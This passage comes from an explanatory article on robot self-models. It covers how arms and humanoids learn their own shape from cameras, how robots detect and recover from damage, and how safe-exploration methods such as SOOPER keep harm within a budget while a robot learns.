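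Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, used a single ordinary camera to train models of two real four-joint arms. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in February 2025. The team collected 12,000 images, each paired with the arm's joint angles, and set aside 2,000 for testing. Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* describes the training data as "just a short video clip", which makes collecting it sound easier than it was.

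The network learns the arm's solid shape by predicting its silhouette. For each pixel, it predicts whether the arm fills each of 64 points along the camera's line of sight and whether the camera can see that point. It then combines these predictions into one pixel of the silhouette. Training reduces the difference between the predicted silhouette and the real image. The fixed camera records more than one side of the arm because the first two joints turn the whole arm in front of it, which is geometrically the same as moving the camera around the arm.

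The finished model takes up 333 KB, compared with 1.1 MB for the earlier approach. To plan a movement, the team used a version that predicts the whole arm to reject poses that overlapped an obstacle, and a version that predicts only the arm's tip to guide an RRT search towards the goal. They used the resulting plan to move a real arm around obstacles to its target.

Hu and colleagues don't give a success rate for this task, so their results can't be compared with the 92 out of 95 in the five-camera study. They also gave the planner the position and size of each obstacle in advance. They measured the model's accuracy only on flat images, which they acknowledge as a limitation. If the model places the arm 2 cm too close to the camera, the silhouette hardly changes, but the arm could still hit something behind it.

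The arm also had no way to foresee collisions while it was collecting the images. If a joint didn't reach its target within one second, the software treated this as a collision and stopped moving the arm in that direction. This is a reasonable precaution for a small plastic arm, but it detects collisions only after they happen.

### The humanoid that has to find itself first

All these models rely on the robot being the only moving body in the picture. If a person walks through the scene, the training software has to distinguish the robot's body from the person's. Another team, Chen and colleagues, addressed this problem in 2026 with the humanoid described earlier, which is 1.32 metres tall and stood about two metres from one fixed camera.

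Standard image software first outlines the two bodies in each frame. One network then converts the robot's joint angles and heading into a list of 16 numbers, and a second network converts each outline into 16 numbers. The system picks the outline whose numbers are most similar to the first network's. For example, if the joint sensors indicate a raised left arm, the outline of a body with a raised left arm should match best.

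Nobody labels the robot's outline during training. The system is given only the information that one of the two outlines in the current frame belongs to the robot, and that outlines from other moments probably show different poses. It learns to match the joint readings to the current frame more closely than to 31 others. Only the robot's outline changes consistently with its joint angles, so matching that outline is the best way to succeed. When the team gave both outlines equal weight during training instead of favouring the better match, accuracy with a person in view fell from 99.69% to 75.09%.

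The researchers gave the same task to four vision-language models, which are general-purpose networks that answer questions about images. The models received the scene and the joint angles but had not been trained for it. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| System | Robot and person | Two identical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to match joint readings with outlines | 99.69% | 99.50% |
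| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |

The test with identical robots took place in simulation. It was needed because a system could tell a robot from a person by appearance alone, without using the joint readings. LLaVA may have reached 77% this way with a person in view, since it did no better than chance with two robots. The researchers describe all four as at or only slightly above chance, which somewhat understates the 77%. Newer general models may do better, but these scores suggest that a model can describe images well and still be unable to match a list of joint angles to a body.

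Once the system has picked out the robot's outlines, it uses them to train an occupancy model. To test how much this depends on picking the right body, the researchers replaced some of the robot's outlines with those of the other body. They then measured the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.902 with only correct outlines, 0.867 with 90% correct, 0.716 with 70%, 0.522 with 60% and 0.107 with 50%, when the training data contained no consistent evidence of which body was the robot's. The outlines that the system had picked itself gave 0.902, the same as using only correct ones.

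Even a moderate number of wrong outlines made the model predict a faint "ghost" body where the other body stood. A planner would probably reject safe movements near a person, because it would treat the person's position as occupied by the robot. With more wrong outlines, the predicted body became blurred, which is more dangerous because the planner might miss the real arm.

The team then tested the model on physical tasks. A person placed a small night-light on a table, and the robot used the model's gradient to find angles for the seven joints of its left arm that would bring its hand to the light. The team counted an attempt as a success if the light came on, which happened when the centre of the hand was within about 100 mm. The robot succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts, and its closest distance to the light averaged 51 mm. When it copied 50 whole-body poses from a person, its average error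 was 36 mm.

In a harder task, the team put the light behind a board with a circular hole 200 mm across. They used RRT to search for a path, rejecting poses that would hit the board according to two occupancy models, one of the whole body and one of the hand. The hand got within 100 mm of the light in 10 of 14 settings, or 71%. With so few trials, the 95% interval runs from 42% to 92%. The four failures were not necessarily collisions, because success was judged by distance to the light. The hand is 115 mm wide, so it has only about 42 mm of clearance on each side when centred in the hole. An error as large as the average miss in the reaching task would be enough to hit the edge.

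### Why not use the manufacturer's model?

For a new, rigid robot with known dimensions, the manufacturer's geometric model is usually better than a learned one. Hu, Lin and Lipson used the arm's design files as the reference for its true shape, and Schulze and Lipson measured errors against the simulator's model of the robot. By that standard, a learned model can at best match the supplied one. An average error of 2.4 cm is also too large for many tasks that industrial arms routinely perform.

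Known geometry can also provide guarantees. *Hölder Signed Distance* (2026) presents a distance measure that is positive only when two shapes are apart. It gave false alarms in about 0.7% of 500,000 random arrangements of simple solids. The learned models above offer no comparable guarantee. The measure is also differentiable, so a planner can get a gradient without using a neural network. But the guarantee covers only the shapes included in the calculation. In the earlier example of the arm and the tool, the software could prove that the empty hand was safe while the tool hit the wall.

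Learning is more helpful when a tool has an awkward shape or the robot's grip on it varies. If the tool is a standard one in a fixed mount, an engineer can simply add its measurements to the supplied model. An occupancy model trained on an empty hand omits the tool, just as the manufacturer's model does, until the robot has collected new images with the tool. The advantage of learning therefore depends on how easily the robot can update its model.

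Wear is a weaker case for learning than it first appears. Lipson argues that a learned simulation can change along with the robot as parts wear or break. But if a shoulder joint is off by 1 degree, the hand of a half-metre arm moves by less than 1 cm, which is smaller than the average error of Schulze and Lipson's model. For such small changes, it's better to recalibrate the numbers in the supplied model. Learning has a clearer advantage when a link bends or breaks, because adjusting joint angles can't describe the new shape. (The five-camera team and Hu, Lin and Lipson also tested their models on damaged arms.)

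The case for learning to control a robot is strongest when its body is soft, but this isn't yet true of predicting collisions. The Jacobian method described in MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* can control a soft hand with no internal sensors, but it predicts only small movements from the current pose. An occupancy model that takes only joint angles can't describe such a hand, because the hand's shape also depends on what it is pressing against. Hu and colleagues leave soft robots to future work and suggest adding measurements of motor current or joint torque.

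Learning is also the obvious choice if nobody has a reliable description of the robot, for example because a hobbyist built it or someone modified it without keeping records. A model with an error of 1 or 2% is much better than none if the robot keeps a margin large enough to cover the error.

A robot can also combine learned models with known geometry. The arm model in *Physics-Informed Eikonal Caging* learns the shape of each link separately, then uses the known geometry of the joints to put the links together. A bent forearm should therefore require a new model of the forearm only. A planner could also search quickly with a learned model and check the final path against exact geometry, as long as a camera has confirmed that the geometry still matches the robot. This seems best for most rigid arms, since the learned model would save time and the final safety check would not depend on it.

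### What a collision test leaves out

Occupancy models predict only geometry, so they miss some of the ways a movement can go wrong. They predict where the body will be if the joints reach certain angles, but not whether a heavy arm will overshoot those angles when it stops. The robot also needs a controller, like the one by Wullt and colleagues, to keep the arm close to its planned path.

The models also don't predict force. Brushing a curtain and striking someone's head both count as collisions, although only the blow to the head is likely to cause injury. Touching the night-light was a collision too, and the planner had to treat it as the goal. To work safely in contact with people, a robot also needs limits on force and pressure, which can't be calculated from its shape alone.

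An occupancy model also leaves out balance. If a humanoid leans over a table to reach a cup, the model can correctly predict that the robot's arm will clear the edge. The movement would then pass the collision test even if leaning that far made the robot fall onto the table.

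## How does a robot notice damage and keep working?

A robot can notice damage by comparing its self-model's predictions with what its sensors measure. If the gap is unusually large, the robot can look for the cause and correct the model, or it can skip the diagnosis and search for a behaviour that still works. In the main experiments, recovery took between about half a minute and half an hour. The fastest methods need a lot of preparation before the damage happens, and continuing to work may hide a fault or make it worse.

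### Working out which part has failed

Chen and colleagues used five depth cameras to test detection, identification and updating on their arm. In one test, they unplugged the data cable of the second-to-last motor, so its joint stayed at 90° whatever the command. In another, they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm, which extended its reach.

To detect a change, the software measures how far the predicted shape is from the shape the cameras record. It then compares this error with earlier errors at the same joint angles, because the self-model was never perfect. If the model was always off by 1 cm in a pose, a 1 cm error there doesn't indicate a change, but a 5 cm error probably does.

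The software identifies the cause by using the self-model in reverse. It tries many random sets of joint angles to find the set that best reproduces the observed shape. Suppose the commands for the four joints were 20°, 45°, 30° and 10°, but the best match is 20°, 45°, 90° and 10°. The third joint is at the wrong angle. If the next command for that joint is 60° and the best match is still 90°, its motor is broken. If the inferred angles match every command but the shape is still wrong, the motors work and the body has changed, as it did with the stick.

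Chen and colleagues report that a single observation of the arm is enough to diagnose the damage. One observation can show which joint is in the wrong place, but it can't fully show why. A joint at 90° after a command of 30° might be stuck, or it might still move but always end up 60° too far. The robot needs a second command to tell these apart.

The diagnosis also assumes that only these two types of change can happen, and never both at once. The software might therefore misidentify a bent link. If the forearm bends by 20° just beyond the elbow, the arm looks almost the same as one whose elbow has turned 20° too far, so the software could report a working motor as faulty.

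To update the model, the team had the arm move at random and continued training the old model on the new observations. The update needed only 50 examples, compared with the 7,888 poses in the original dataset, and training took about 8 minutes. Starting from the old model probably reduced the data needed because most of the arm hadn't changed. The update restored the model's accuracy, but the arm still had a dead motor, and the team didn't test how well it could do its tasks afterward.

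### A bent link and a shortened leg

Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on one of their arms, using a single ordinary camera. They replaced a link with a bent one to imitate damage from an overload. The camera images then stopped matching the predicted silhouettes, though this method doesn't identify the cause of a mismatch. They retrained the model with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images, and its errors shrank as training continued. The original model was also built from 10,000 images, so only the smaller sets would reduce data collection.

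A walking robot usually has no outside camera, so Hu and colleagues had their legged robot detect damage from its own motion. A second network estimates how the robot actually moved from seven consecutive onboard camera images, and the robot compares this estimate with its self-model's prediction. To test this, the team fitted the robot with a right hind leg whose last segment they had cut in half. The robot chose a gait that should have carried it straight ahead, but it veered right, and the difference between the predicted and estimated motion was large enough to trigger an alarm.

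To recover, the robot moved at random for about 30 minutes and collected 7,000 steps of data, while the second network supplied the true movement for each step. The original model was trained on 400,000 simulated steps, so retraining took less than 2% as much data. The robot could then walk forward again, although it had to make all those random movements on a broken leg.

A gap between predicted and actual motion could come from damage to the robot's body, but also from a slippery floor or a knock that turned the camera. If the robot retrained its self-model on ice, it would treat the slipping as a property of its legs, and its predictions would be wrong again on carpet. It could reduce this risk by repeating a few commands on a different floor before it retrains.

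### How large a gap should trigger an alarm?

Even an undamaged robot's predictions are slightly wrong, so the alarm should go off only when the prediction error exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is too low, ordinary noise triggers the alarm, and if it is too high, the robot misses real faults.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes a system that predicts the next 15 time steps with a world model and compares the predictions with what happens. If the error is more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the system starts retraining the world model and the policy. It monitors errors in the predicted reward as well as in the sensor readings, because a change in the readings alone doesn't show whether the robot is doing its task worse.

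The effect of moving the threshold is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose a robot checks its prediction error 20 times a second, the errors are normally distributed, and the checks are independent. Suppose also that a fault raises the average error by two standard deviations.

| Threshold above the average | False alarms per hour | Chance that one check detects the fault |
|---|---|---|
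| 2 standard deviations | about 1,640 | 50% |
| 3 standard deviations | about 97 | 16% |
| 4 standard deviations | about 2 | 2% |

The robot has many chances to detect a lasting fault, so even with the highest threshold it would catch this one within a few seconds on average. It is more likely to miss a loose cable that fails only occasionally, or a fault that changes the error much less.

Averaging over time improves the trade-off. If the robot averages 25 checks, the noise shrinks to a fifth, but a lasting fault still shifts the average by the full two standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the healthy and faulty averages would then make both kinds of mistake very rare. The cost is a delay of 1.25 seconds, which is fine for a worn joint but too long if a leg snaps in mid-stride. (The improvement is smaller in practice, because errors a twentieth of a second apart tend to be similar.)

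Averaging over sensors can hide a fault. Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the rear wheels of a one-tenth-scale car, which made it slip and sometimes spin in corners. Its reward fell by about 20%, but the average prediction error hardly changed. When they looked at individual readings, they found a clear peak in the error for how fast the car was turning. Suppose there are 20 independent sensors and a fault shifts one of them by 10 standard deviations. That sensor's error is obvious by itself, but the average of all 20 moves by only about 2.2 of its own standard deviations, which usually isn't enough to cross a threshold of three. Monitoring every sensor separately avoids this problem, but noise in any of the 20 can then set off the alarm, so each threshold has to be a little higher.

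The average of recent errors is also a poor baseline for detecting slow wear. If a motor weakens over several months, the average rises too, so no single day's error stands out. Comparing new errors with the original error, as Chen and colleagues do, would work better, as long as the robot keeps a record of the original.

The best threshold depends on what the alarm does. If it only makes the robot repeat a slow test movement in free space, a false alarm wastes only a few seconds, so the threshold can be low. It seems sensible to require stronger evidence, and so a higher threshold, before stopping a production line or starting half an hour of random movement.

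### Finding another way to walk without a diagnosis

A robot can work around damage without knowing what broke. In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) kept the self-model of the undamaged robot and taught the robot which of the model's predictions to avoid relying on. They criticized the 2006 method, which had let a robot walk again after losing part of a leg, because it can use many tests to correct details of the model that don't matter for the task.

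Their six-legged robot searched for fast gaits in its old self-model and tried one of them for three seconds at regular intervals. After each test, it calculated

gap = |distance predicted by the self-model − distance measured on the robot|

A second model learned to predict this gap from when each leg touches the ground. The search then favoured gaits that were fast in simulation and likely to have a small gap. If the left middle leg has no power, for example, gaits that depend on it cover much less distance than predicted, so the search moves towards gaits that barely use it.

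The whole process took about 20 minutes, including roughly 6 minutes for 25 tests on the robot. The robot's usual gait covered 78 cm in three seconds before the damage and at most 26 cm afterwards, while the new gaits typically covered 30 to 65 cm. The team's own version of the 2006 method found no working gaits on this robot, even though each run took about 250 minutes. The team did only five runs per condition, and another group might have got better results from the older method.

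Keeping the old self-model also helped the robot avoid being misled by measurement errors. The robot used its own camera to measure how far it had travelled. A simpler search method that relied only on this measurement sometimes gave high scores to gaits that made the camera software greatly overestimate the distance. T-Resilience avoided these gaits because the measured distance was so different from the one the self-model predicted. An outdated self-model can therefore still help detect implausible sensor readings.

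T-Resilience fails when the damage changes the robot too much. When the robot lost a hind leg, gaits that were stable in the old model often weren't stable in reality, and about half of the 25 tests tipped the robot over. The software ignored those results, although a fall is strong evidence about which gaits to avoid. The final gaits were not significantly better than those from a simple local search.

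Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014; published in *Nature* in 2015), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, made recovery much faster by running the simulations before any damage occurred. Their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, prepares a map of many ways to walk. The map sorts gaits by the share of time that each of the robot's six legs spends on the ground. Each share can take five values, which gives 15,625 combinations, and the finished map contained a gait for about 13,000 of them. Building a map took 40 million simulated trials and about two weeks on one computer, but engineers need to do this only once for each robot design.

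When its performance drops, the robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures the result. It then adjusts its predictions for similar gaits. After the first trial, ignoring measurement noise, the rule is

new prediction = old prediction + similarity × (measured speed − predicted speed)

Suppose the first gait is predicted to reach 0.30 m/s but reaches only 0.05, a shortfall of 0.25. The predicted speed of a gait with a similarity of 0.8 to the first then falls from 0.28 m/s to 0.08. The prediction for a very different gait, with a similarity of 0.1, falls only from 0.25 to about 0.23, so the robot would probably try something like it next. The method also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is still uncertain. The robot stops testing when a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

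The physical robot recovered from four kinds of leg damage in a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials. Its new gaits had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 m/s, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 m/s for a standard gait on the damaged robot. The method also worked on an eight-joint arm with 14 combinations of stuck or misaligned joints, usually in less than 30 seconds.

The method's main assumption is that some behaviours that work on the intact robot will also work on the damaged one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) notes that this is mainly true of complex robots, such as humanoids or robots with many legs. A six-legged robot that loses a leg still has many gaits to choose from, but a two-legged robot that loses one doesn't. The map also ranks gaits only by speed, so it doesn't show how much each gait strains the remaining legs.

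Each new robot design also needs its own map. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) tests soft robots without a map and allows each robot only nine complete trials after a motor failure. If the search finds nothing better, the robot can go back to its usual gait, however impaired that gait is by the damage. This precaution makes sense for any of these methods, because the search shouldn't leave the robot worse off.

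### Adapting within seconds

Some learned controllers can adapt to damage without a separate search. Engineers train the controller in simulation on many versions of the robot, including ones with weak motors or broken legs. The controller receives recent commands and sensor readings as input, so if a leg stops responding, the input changes and the controller can produce different commands almost at once, without new training. However, the engineers have to anticipate roughly what could go wrong, because the new commands may not help with a fault unlike anything in the simulations.

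Domberg and Schildbach's system, by contrast, doesn't need to anticipate the fault but has to retrain after it. When they cut the speed of the three motors in one leg of a simulated quadruped to a third, the robot took about four minutes on average to walk steadily again, and sometimes fell over in the meantime. In one run it never walked steadily again, and the system eventually stopped trying to recover.

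In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of faults to anticipate by choosing a different kind of body. They point out that a recent controller for quadrupeds with broken legs had to cover thousands of damage states. Their robot wrist uses architected materials, which have an internal structure designed to give them particular properties. Each of its six actuators is a plastic lattice that lengthens or shortens when a motor twists it.

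A lattice has a limited number of links, so the team could describe damage using a list of 54 possible cuts and burns. Up to three of these at once gives more than 26,000 combinations, but the effects of separate cuts roughly add up, so the team didn't need to collect data on every combination. They recorded about six hours of data from intact and damaged actuators and trained a network to predict forces from an actuator's shape and damage.

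After new damage, the system finds the weighted mixture of predictions for 30 representative damage states that best fits the measured forces. This took 37 seconds for one actuator, including 30 seconds of data collection. For the whole wrist, it took 60 seconds of data collection and 4.5 seconds of computing. In a test of sliding along a curved surface by touch, the wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path both before the damage and after adapting to it. Without adapting, it lost contact and failed.

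These times don't include the time needed to notice the damage. In the sliding test, the wrist was only a passive sensor, and an ordinary robot arm provided the movement. The method also needs known forces to adapt, which the team measured with a separate force sensor. They suggest that a robot elsewhere could pick up a reference weight instead. The approach would be hard to copy on a metal leg, which can bend or crack in countless ways.

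The experiment also showed that a repair can make a self-model wrong. After the team glued cut actuators back together, some were stiffer than the originals and others softer, by 6% to 12%. A robot should therefore check its self-model after repairs as well as after accidents.

### When a damaged robot should stop

Hu, who led the bent-link study, argues that robots should keep working through damage. In The Engineer's *robots learn resilience by observing their motions* (2025), he gives the example of a welding arm in a car factory that gets knocked out of alignment. It could watch itself, adjust its movements and resume welding, which would save time and money. This is reasonable if the arm is only misaligned, but the knock might also have cracked a joint, and the arm could then weld perfectly until the joint broke.

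Compensating for damage can also speed up failure. Suppose a worn bearing makes a joint harder to turn, and the controller responds with 20% more current. The joint moves correctly again, but the motor's windings produce 44% more heat, because heat rises with the square of the current. Similarly, a limping robot puts more load on its remaining legs.

Updating the self-model also hides the fault from the alarm. The alarm goes off when the robot's movement differs from the model's prediction, and retraining reduces that difference. Once the model correctly predicts that the robot will limp, limping no longer sets off the alarm. If a crack then grows slowly while the robot keeps retraining, each change may be too small to set off the alarm, even though the total change is large.

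The robot can avoid this by keeping its original self-model and continuing to compare its body with it. The updated model would guide its movements, and the original would show how far the robot has drifted from its designed condition. If the drift passes a fixed limit, the robot should stop adapting and ask for a repair, even if it still performs well. It should also report every update to a person. A diagnosis makes this report much more useful, since a mechanic learns more from "the third motor is stuck" than from "the robot has changed its gait". With the map-based method, the only hint about which leg is damaged is that the gaits that still work tend to use it least.

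How long a damaged robot should keep working depends on where it is. Domberg and Schildbach contrast an inspection robot in a factory with a rover on another planet. The inspection robot should adapt just enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, because more experiments could worsen the damage or endanger nearby equipment. Nobody can come to repair the rover, so it may have to keep trying even at the risk of more damage. Most robots that work near people are much more like the inspection robot. But stopping at once isn't always safe, since a legged robot may fall if its motors switch off, and an arm may drop what it is holding.

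The robot also needs to test an updated self-model before relying on it at full speed. Nguyen and colleagues find that existing safeguards for robots that update themselves largely overlook changes to the body. A safety filter that still uses the old model could approve a movement that the damaged arm can't carry out, but a new model adopted after 50 examples has had little testing. Until the new model has correctly predicted a range of slow movements, the robot could carry out an action only if both models predict that it is safe.

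## How can a robot explore without exceeding a limit on harm?

A robot can keep harm within a limit while it learns if it starts with a cautious policy that already respects the limit. It then tries something new only if switching back to that policy afterwards would still keep harm within the limit, even under the most pessimistic model that fits its data. Researchers have proved that this works under certain assumptions, and a small physical race car has learned this way. But the limit applies to average harm, so accidents can still happen, and real robots often don't meet the assumptions.

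### A budget for harm

The constrained Markov decision process describes this problem mathematically. At each time step t, the robot is in a state s, takes an action a, and receives two numbers, a reward r for progress on its task and a cost c for harm. The cost might be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. The robot looks for the policy that achieves

the highest expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), while the expected value of Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) stays at or below d

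Here d is the budget for harm. The discount factor γ is slightly less than 1 and gives later rewards and costs less weight.

A simpler approach is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, but then engineers have to guess the right penalty. Suppose a delivery robot earns 6 points on a careful route and 10 points on a fast route where it hits something once. A penalty of 3 per collision lowers the fast route's score to 7, so the robot still takes it, while a penalty of 5 lowers the score to 5, so the robot takes the careful route. A limit of 0.1 collisions per trip rules out the fast route however many points it earns.

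### Why ordinary training exceeds the budget

Many training methods for constrained problems find the right penalty by trial and error. One common family, called primal-dual methods, adjusts the penalty λ after each round of training:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured cost − d)

If the limit on harm is 1, the penalty for harm rises when the robot causes 3 and falls when it causes 0.5. The harm caused by the policy usually settles near the limit, but if the penalty starts too low, it rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit.

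Exceeding the limit during training is fine in simulation, where only the final policy matters. On a real robot, 100 training episodes that each cause 3 units of harm add up to 300 units, even if the final policy causes only 0.9 per episode. Safe exploration therefore requires the policy used in every episode, including the first, to meet the limit.

No method can do this without prior knowledge, so all the methods below start with something that people already know to be safe.

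### Planning for the worst plausible model

The robot's data never determine exactly how it will respond to a command, so model-based methods keep a set of models that all fit the data. The set contains every model f that stays within the stated uncertainty of the main prediction, |f − μ| ≤ βσ. A policy counts as safe only if its expected cost stays within the budget under the worst model in the set:

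max over plausible f of cost(policy, f) ≤ d

Suppose a robot car is driving towards an obstacle 2.2 m away, and three models that fit its data predict stopping distances of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3 m. The third model predicts a collision, so the car has to slow down earlier, even though the average prediction of about 2.0 m would let it stop in time. If it then brakes from a lower speed and stops sooner than the third model predicted, it can discard that model. The longest remaining prediction is then 2.0 m, so the car can attempt the original manoeuvre.

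Like the 2006 Cornell robot, a robot using this method keeps several candidate models and uses their disagreement to decide what to try next. Unlike that robot, it also uses the disagreement to determine which actions it must not try yet.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone don't make a robot safe, because its planner can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Checking actions against the worst plausible model counteracts this. There are usually infinitely many plausible models, so a robot can't check them all, and the methods differ mainly in how they get around this.

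### From a pendulum to whole policies

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defined safety as the ability to recover. The simulated robot was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright. The motor is too weak to stop the rod from falling once it leans too far.

They used a Lyapunov function to find which positions are safe. This function gives a number, v, that is zero when the rod is upright and at rest, and positive otherwise. It works like height in a valley. If every step from anywhere in a region of low v reduces v further, the rod never leaves the region and eventually ends up upright. Suppose v is now 5.0 and the model predicts 4.6 for the next step, give or take 0.3. Even the worst case, 4.9, is lower than 5.0, so the step is safe. If the uncertainty is 0.6, the worst case is 5.2 and recovery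 isn't guaranteed.

The robot started with a policy that was safe only near the upright position, and with a model that underestimated the rod's mass and ignored friction. It took measurements at the points in the safe region where its predictions were most uncertain, and the region expanded as the model improved. After 50 measurements, the region was much larger, the policy performed far better, and the rod had never fallen.

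This method is hard to scale because it checks a grid of states. A pendulum has only an angle and a speed, so 100 values of each give 10,000 points to check. A robot with 12 joints has 24 angles and speeds, which would give 10⁴⁸ points. The team also fixed β at 2 because the value the theory requires made learning too slow. With this shortcut, the confidence level applies to each state separately, not to all of them at once.

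In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) avoided the grid by requiring every plan to end somewhere safe. They assumed that engineers supply a backup controller and a region in which it keeps the robot safe. For a self-driving car, the backup controller could simply keep the car in the middle of its lane at low speed. The car may explore outside this region only if it has a plan for getting back.

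The model's predictions are uncertain, so the software predicts an ellipsoid of possible states for each step of the plan instead of a single state. Every ellipsoid must lie within the limits, and the last must fit inside the safe region. If the software can't find a new plan at the next step, the car follows the rest of the old one, which ends in the safe region. The ellipsoids tend to grow with each step, so the software can't plan very far ahead.

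Koller and colleagues also required a stricter form of safety than staying within a budget. The probability that the robot never breaks a limit must be at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen in advance. But the method has to solve an optimization problem at every time step, and the team tested it only on a simulated pendulum. They acknowledge that a suitable backup controller and safe region are hard to find for robots in general.

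*ActSafe*, by As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), keeps a set of safe policies instead of safe states. It starts with at least one policy known to be safe and adds another if

worst-case cost of a safe policy + allowance for the difference between the two policies ≤ d

Suppose the limit on harm is 1.0 and the known policy's worst-case harm is 0.7. A slightly different policy that needs an allowance of 0.2 can join the set, but one that needs 0.4 can't. If new data reduce the known policy's worst-case harm to 0.5, the policy that needs 0.4 can join too.

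The best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and a robot that only seeks reward may never gather the evidence needed to reach it. The robot therefore has a reason to collect data that don't help with its task. ActSafe spends a fixed number of episodes reducing uncertainty, then pursues reward. Its developers proved that the method stays safe and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. In harder simulations, some with camera images, a practical version broke the limits significantly less often than other methods, which is weaker than the proven guarantee of safety.

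### SOOPER's rule for giving up in time

SOOPER, the method by Wendl and colleagues, lets the robot work on its task from the first episode. The robot starts with a prior policy, which is a cautious policy that engineers train in a simulator or on existing data. This policy is both the fallback and the starting point for learning.

The robot learns a world model in the form of an ensemble of neural networks, and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty σ. Before each action, it calculates a score:

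score = cost so far + γᵗ × (predicted cost + uncertainty penalty)

The predicted cost covers the proposed action and everything after it, assuming the robot follows the prior policy from the next step onwards. The uncertainty penalty is λ times the ensemble disagreement, added up over the same imagined future. If λ is large enough, the sum of the predicted cost and the penalty is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model, so the robot doesn't have to search for that model. If the sum is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the prior policy.

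Suppose the budget is 1.0, the robot has already caused a cost of 0.40, and the discount weight γᵗ is 0.8. (With γ = 0.99, the weight falls to 0.8 after about 22 steps.)

| | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Score | 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 1.12 |
| Result | Allowed | Switch to the prior policy |

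The model predicts the same harm from both actions, but its prediction for the second is too uncertain. At this level of predicted harm, the robot can accept any penalty below 0.45. If more data reduce the disagreement enough, the robot can try the second action in a later episode.

The rule works because the score includes the harm expected if the robot switches to the prior policy after the action. Before taking the familiar action, the robot checked that it could switch immediately afterwards and still expect to stay within the limit. If the next action fails the test, the robot can therefore still switch. It then has to follow the prior policy for the rest of the episode, because the harm was predicted on that assumption.

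The theory gives a formula for λ:

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β / noise

Here C is roughly the highest possible harm per step, n is the number of variables that describe the robot's state, and noise is the standard deviation of the random disturbances. For the race car described below, which has seven state variables, λ is about 7,200 if C is 1, γ is 0.99, β is 2 and the noise is 0.1. A disagreement of 0.0001 in one step would then add 0.7 to the score, so a robot with a limit of 1 would hardly ever leave its prior policy. The team presumably used much smaller values. In a simulated task, raising λ made the robot more reliably safe but worsened its performance.

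### How SOOPER learns something better

A robot that always switched to its prior policy in time would be safe but might never improve. SOOPER therefore trains a new policy inside the world model, where mistakes do no harm. Whenever the new policy proposes an action that would trigger the switch, the imagined episode ends, and the new policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. To earn more, the new policy must find a better way to do the task without triggering the switch.

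This also simplifies training. The imagined task has no separate limit on harm, so ordinary reinforcement learning can solve it. When Wendl and colleagues didn't end the imagined episodes early, the robot got no signal that it was triggering the switch, and its level of harm stayed high in two tasks.

SOOPER also adds a bonus to the imagined reward in proportion to the ensemble's disagreement. Suppose one action has a reward of 1.0 and a disagreement of 0.1, and another has a reward of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.5. If the bonus equals the disagreement, the second action scores higher, at 1.3 to 1.1. Disagreement makes an action more attractive during training but harder to approve on the real robot, so the robot looks for the most informative actions that stay within the limit on harm. In a simulated task, the robot explored too little to find better safe policies when the bonus was too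 small, and explored at the expense of the task when it was too large.

### What the two theorems promise

The first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER's expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. It depends on these assumptions:

- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution. (The team argues that this can be relaxed.)
- Small changes in state or action cause only limited changes in movement, reward and cost, and the engineers know the constants that set these limits.
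- The robot's true behaviour is smooth in a more specific mathematical sense, with a known bound on its complexity.
- The prior policy meets the limit under every model that is plausible at the start.
- The model is calibrated, so the true behaviour stays within its stated uncertainty for all states and actions in all episodes.

The second theorem is about performance. Regret is the difference between the reward the robot earned and what the best safe policy would have earned, added up over all episodes. After N episodes, it is at most proportional to

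Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the robot. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average regret per episode eventually approaches zero. Unlike ActSafe's theorem, this one also covers the reward lost during learning.

The bound doesn't help much in predicting how fast a robot will learn. Even if Γ grew only as fast as the natural logarithm of N, the bound on average regret would rise for about the first 1,100 episodes before falling, and one of the team's simulated tasks allowed only 200 episodes. The theorem also assumes that the prior policy is at least as safe as the best policy from every state. If it isn't, the robot can still stay within the budget, but it may end up with only the best policy it can safely reach.

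### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including making a humanoid walk and driving around obstacles. They trained each prior policy with the wrong physics, such as a different pole length or weaker motors, and then let the robot continue learning with the right physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning in all five tasks. It also did at least as well as every other method that respected the limit.

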